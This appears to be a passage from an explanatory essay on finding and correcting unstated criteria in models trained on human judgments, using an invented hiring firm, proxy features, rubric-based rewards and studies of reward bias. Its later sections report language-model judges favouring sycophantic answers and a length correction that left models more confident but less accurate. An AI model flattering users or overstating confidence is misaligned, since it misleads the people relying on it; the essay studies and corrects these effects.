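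If only the finished model is available, the auditor should first try a wide variety of cases to find possible criteria, then test each one with counterfactual edits. The evidence for starting broadly is better than for the other two orders because *AuditBench* compared tools on the same models, though these were chatbots and not hiring models. Running the cases on the base model as well, if possible, helps identify tendencies that predate the training under investigation. Asking the model what it weighs takes little effort and may suggest candidates, but the result from Atkinson and colleagues is a good reason to test its answers too. Even a confirmed preference may come from the base model and not from the evaluators, as the experiment by Christian and colleagues showed. Separating the two sources requires the training comparisons or new judgments from people.

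## Deciding which criteria to keep and correcting the rest

A firm that has confirmed an unstated criterion has to decide whether to keep it. If the criterion reflects skill, it belongs in the guideline. If it comes from prejudice, or from an accident such as the layout of a form, the firm will want to remove it from the model.

### Whether to keep a criterion

Three questions help with this decision, in the following order.

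1. Does the criterion predict the outcome that the stated goal names?
2. Do the evaluators endorse it when they see it?
3. Is it lawful, and fair to the people they judge?

An organisation should first test whether a criterion predicts anything useful, because evidence can settle that question and a criterion that fails the test rarely needs further discussion. The invented firm wants people who will do the job well, so it should check whether graduates of favoured universities (P) perform better than colleagues with the same test result (T) and experience (E). By the rule of thumb for audits, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in performance takes about 64 hires from each group, and detecting a fifth of a standard deviation takes 400. The firm also has to allow for selection, because if it set a higher bar for other applicants, the ones it hired would look unusually good.

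The firm can find out whether the recruiters endorse the criterion by showing them their own decisions. Among applicants with a good test result and no experience, they interviewed 67% of those from favoured universities and 38% of the rest. Some recruiters may be dismayed, while others may reply that those universities teach something the test doesn't measure, which the firm can then check. The firm shouldn't keep a criterion that fails to predict performance just because recruiters approve of it, since people can endorse a prejudice. Approval matters more for criteria that aren't meant to predict anything, such as giving people the benefit of the doubt about a rule violation.

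A criterion can be unacceptable even if it predicts performance and recruiters approve of it. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) distinguishes two legal ideas of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of the group they belong to, as the program at St George's did. *Disparate impact* means that a criterion which looks neutral disadvantages one group more than others. A preference for certain universities could have a disparate impact if most of their graduates are men. Fairness also depends on whether applicants can do anything about a criterion, as they can when they practise for a work-sample test but not when they are judged on where they studied.

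Sometimes the guideline is incomplete and the evaluators are right. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, such as drafting questions for a first client interview. For each task, the researchers prompted a language model to write versions at three levels of quality. The lawyers scored work against a *rubric*, a list of criteria that legal experts had written for the task, and also compared versions in pairs. Rankings from the pairwise comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for rankings from the rubric scores. With only three versions per task, a few swapped places change the correlation a lot. The gap was smaller for individual judgments, which favoured the better version 67% of the time in pairwise comparisons and 54% of the time in rubric scoring. The lawyers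 were probably responding to something that the rubrics left out or weighted badly, although people may also compare two documents more reliably than they score one.

In Cowgill's hiring experiment, by contrast, the screeners were wrong. They would have rejected strong candidates, many of whom came from less prestigious colleges or had no referral.

### Why decisions alone cannot settle it

The recruiters' decisions can't show whether their preference reflects a value, such as wanting colleagues from a background like their own, or a mistake, such as overestimating what the favoured universities teach.

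Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) explains the person's behaviour π if p(R) = π.

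1. Suppose an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Further observation then adds nothing.
2. Pick any reward function at all. A planner that ignores it and always produces π will fit, so the behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.
3. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. The complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.
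4. Some absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. In one, the person wants nothing and just does what π prescribes. In another, the person's only goal is to do what π prescribes. Both need little more than a description of π, and any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce π. These explanations are therefore close to the shortest possible.
5. Now take the explanation that seems right and reverse both parts, so that the person wants the opposite and is systematically wrong about how to get it. The behaviour is the same, and the program only needs an extra instruction to flip two signs.

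In the hiring case, the reversed explanation is that the recruiters want the worst applicants and keep mistaking the best ones for the worst. Nobody would believe this, but neither the recruiters' decisions nor a preference for simpler explanations rules it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument, because human behaviour is complicated and a complicated explanation could still be the shortest way to produce it. Even then, the reversed explanation would remain a problem, because it is about as short as the sensible one.

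*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for people who learn from experience. Suppose that half of a recruiter's hires from favoured universities succeed, but she mistakes half of the failures for successes. Her perceived success rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. If she starts with the same beliefs as an accurate recruiter whose hires from those universities succeed 75% of the time, the two will behave identically, and no method based only on their choices can tell them apart. An observer who can arrange outcomes may be able to. Someone with confirmation bias discounts evidence against what they already believe, so after a long enough run of arranged failures they will stick with an option that an accurate person would abandon. This test can fail if the bias doesn't depend on the person's beliefs.

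Modest assumptions can rule out many of the rival explanations. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's goals in some of the tasks. Both versions exclude the reversed explanation. In simulations, learning the person's biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network used to learn them introduced errors larger than this gain.

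Other assumptions help to different degrees. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to choose well. It finds that if an observer assumes only that they eventually stop making costly mistakes, their choices reveal which option they prefer in each situation but not how they rank the others. The observer can learn more by assuming that people choose better options more often, as the Bradley–Terry model does. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that observing a person's choices in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant.

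A bias can even help an observer infer someone's preferences, if the observer knows what the bias is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one they prefer. An overoptimistic person heads for the larger one, which shows their preference.

Evidence other than behaviour can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet with a strong poker hand. She may want to win and think, from the cards, that her hand is better, or she may want Bob to win and think, from his confident manner, that his is. Seeing how she reached the decision would distinguish these motives. A firm can't inspect its recruiters' minds, but it can ask them what they value and check how the people they hired turned out. It should ask in more than one way, because research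 that Armstrong and Mindermann cite found that the order of questions changes what people report about their own values.

### Deleting the feature

Suppose the firm decides that the university should not count and deletes P from the training data. The résumés still show who belongs to a particular club, though the recruiters never look at this. Twenty percent of applicants attended a favoured university, and 60% of them belong to the club, compared with 5% of other applicants. These membership rates are the same whatever the applicants' test results and experience.

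Of 1,000 applicants, 160 are club members. Of these members, 120 (75%) went to a favoured university, compared with 80 of the 840 non-members (about 10%). Among applicants with both T and E, the recruiters interview 85% of favoured graduates and 62% of the rest. A model given only club membership will predict an interview rate of 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 62% = 79% for members and, by the same calculation, 64% for non-members.

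| Applicants with T and E | Recruiters | Model without P | Model without P or the club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured university, member | 85% | 79% | 67% |
| Favoured university, not a member | 85% | 64% | 67% |
| Other university, member | 62% | 79% | 67% |
| Other university, not a member | 62% | 64% | 67% |

Deleting P reduces the average gap between the two kinds of university from 22 points to 8. But it also gives club members from other universities an advantage that the recruiters never gave them. Each further proxy the model uses would move the gap back toward 22 points. The firm can delete the club as well, but only if it knows the club matters.

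Real applications contain many proxies. Isley and colleagues used 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as correct, then created biased ones by adding points to men's scores and subtracting them from women's. They trained models on embeddings of the application text and left out the gender field. With an average shift of 2.5 points in each direction, a model that admitted the top fifth of applicants took almost no women.

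The researchers then replaced names, pronouns and other gendered words with neutral ones. A model could tell a randomly chosen man from a randomly chosen woman 99.6% of the time using the original text, and still 81% of the time using the neutral text.

They also derived a formula for how much of the bias a model passes on. If b is the average shift, changing the gender cues in an application from female to male changes its predicted score by

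−0.67 + 2b × 0.91

The 0.91 measures how strongly the embeddings reflect the altered cues. With b = 1, the male version scores about 1.15 points higher. The −0.67 means a model trained on the correct scores rated the male versions *lower*. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed qualifications correlated with gender, so the model used gender as a proxy for them. Models with richer information showed almost no such gap. Using gender as a proxy could also explain why Amazon's models marked down the word "women's", even if its recruiters had been fair.

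Another option is to keep the feature during training and remove its effect afterwards. The invented firm's model would learn the weight of 1.2 on P, leaving none of P's effect to be attributed to the club, and the firm would then score everyone as if P were 0. This works because the firm recorded P and P's effect is added to the others. Isley and colleagues tried something similar by averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. This removed the gap between the versions but penalised women, because it also removed the −0.67, which had been making up for missing information.

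### Changing the labels or the judging

Movva and colleagues swapped the winners in 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs and showed that relabelling can work, but it requires knowing which labels to change. Of every 100 applicants with T, E and P, the invented firm's recruiters interview about 22 more than they would without their preference for P, and the records don't identify those 22. The firm could have recruiters judge a sample of files again with the university hidden, although recruiters who know what the club is might still guess the university.

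The film experiment with rushed and unhurried choices suggests that slower judging may help if the criterion is a shortcut. Changing the question can also help. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* judged quality better when they compared two documents, and they took less than half as long. But comparisons don't record the reasons for a choice, which makes an unstated criterion harder to notice. Training a model on job performance avoids using the recruiters' labels, but if results are available only for the people the recruiters selected, the model can reverse their bias.

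### Scoring explicit rubric items

A developer can allow the model to use only approved information, instead of removing suspect information. Isley and colleagues worked with the admissions staff to draw up 396 items, such as grades in particular courses, seniority at work and the strength of each recommendation. Language models scored every application on these items, and a simple model learned how much weight to give each.

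At every level of injected bias, the rubric model chose the most gender-balanced and best-qualified class of all the methods compared. It was less accurate than the models that used embeddings at predicting the biased scores, but more accurate at predicting the original scores. A firm that chose its model by how well it predicted past decisions would therefore have picked one that selected a less balanced and less qualified class.

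The test was favourable because the admissions officers who gave the scores that counted as correct also helped write the rubric, and because the injected bias depended only on gender. Real bias can also distort the weights on legitimate items. Isley and colleagues point out that if women do more public service, labels biased against women may teach the model to undervalue it. At the invented firm, a rubric containing only T and E could inflate the weight on T, as leaving P out of the regression did.

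Developers can use rubrics as rewards for chatbots too. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 behaviours that a language model can score separately. They used 89 of these in their experiments. They had three open models rank sets of answers using the constitution as a guide, then fitted a set of weights for the behaviours to each model's rankings.

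The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but Gemma 3 12B's rankings still favoured sycophantic answers, other things being equal. Its weight on sycophancy was positive, while Qwen3 14B's was close to zero and GPT-OSS 20B's was negative. Some of the 89 behaviours may overlap, so Gemma could have been rewarding something that tends to accompany sycophancy, such as warmth.

The researchers then changed the weight by hand to penalise sycophancy, chose the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and trained the models on those answers. They tested each model by asking it to rate the same piece of writing after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. The penalty substantially reduced the difference between the ratings in all three models, even for a kind of text left out of training. Some difference remained, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

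In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to preference labels for job recommendations. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the stereotypes and also recommended films more stereotypically. Rubric-based rewards passed on much less of the stereotyping. The rubric could record that an answer treated men and women differently but not which of them it favoured, so the reward model had little information about the stereotype to learn from.

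A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than no rubric at all. In *C2* (2026), one language-model judge was right 61% of the time without a rubric, 75% with a good one and 49% with a poor one. Part of this gap comes from how the rubrics were rated, because the ratings depended partly on how well a rubric distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that a fixed list of generic criteria worked less well than criteria written for each prompt. Its best results overall came from letting a judge weigh the criteria itself, but explicit weights are easier to inspect, and the correction by Gaebler and colleagues depended on them.

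### When a correction moves the bias

Correcting one criterion can increase a model's reliance on another, much as deleting the university shifted weight to the club. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. In their experiment with a length penalty, the average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. This is probably because cautious wording makes answers longer, and reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident.

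The usual tests of a reward model can miss a failed correction. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of every answer, because the correction's success depends on the answers the chatbot gives after training. The same corrected reward can work with one starting model and fail with another.

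A published correction for length shows how an average can mislead. It reduced the average correlation between reward and length across a whole test set from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four most advanced of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before.

They reviewed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to confirm that a bias had disappeared rather than shifted to something else. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different starting models, or to select among their answers, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. Such a test can still miss a shift to something that nobody measured. The rubric experiments by Gaebler and colleagues don't rule out such a shift either, because they selected from a fixed set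 of answers, and reinforcement learning could put more pressure on behaviours that the rubric omits.

### What rubrics leave out

Rubrics may also discard good judgment that nobody has managed to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much of people's preferences written criteria can capture. They collected judgments on 2.8 million texts, such as which papers won prizes and which jokes got the most votes. For each of 42 tasks, they compared a model trained on the texts with one given only their scores on written criteria. They also allowed for criteria their search had missed, estimating these from how often the last rounds still found new ones.

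Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. As a model gave more weight to the written criteria, it lost more of the predictable preference that those criteria did not capture.

Spangher and colleagues do not call the remainder tacit knowledge, because they ruled out only some other explanations. The remainder could also include prejudices that the judges share. In the admissions experiment, the models that read the full text predicted the biased scores better than the rubric did, but they did so by learning the injected bias. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, however, seem to have recognised real quality that their rubrics missed.

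A firm can test whether its unstated criteria are useful by training one model on rubric scores and another on the full files. It can then check whether, among people with equal rubric scores, those the full-file model rates higher do better at the job. If they do, someone should read their files, try to name what the rubric is missing and add it. If nobody can name it, the firm has a reason to leave that part of the decision to people, as Spangher and colleagues recommend for work that written criteria capture poorly.
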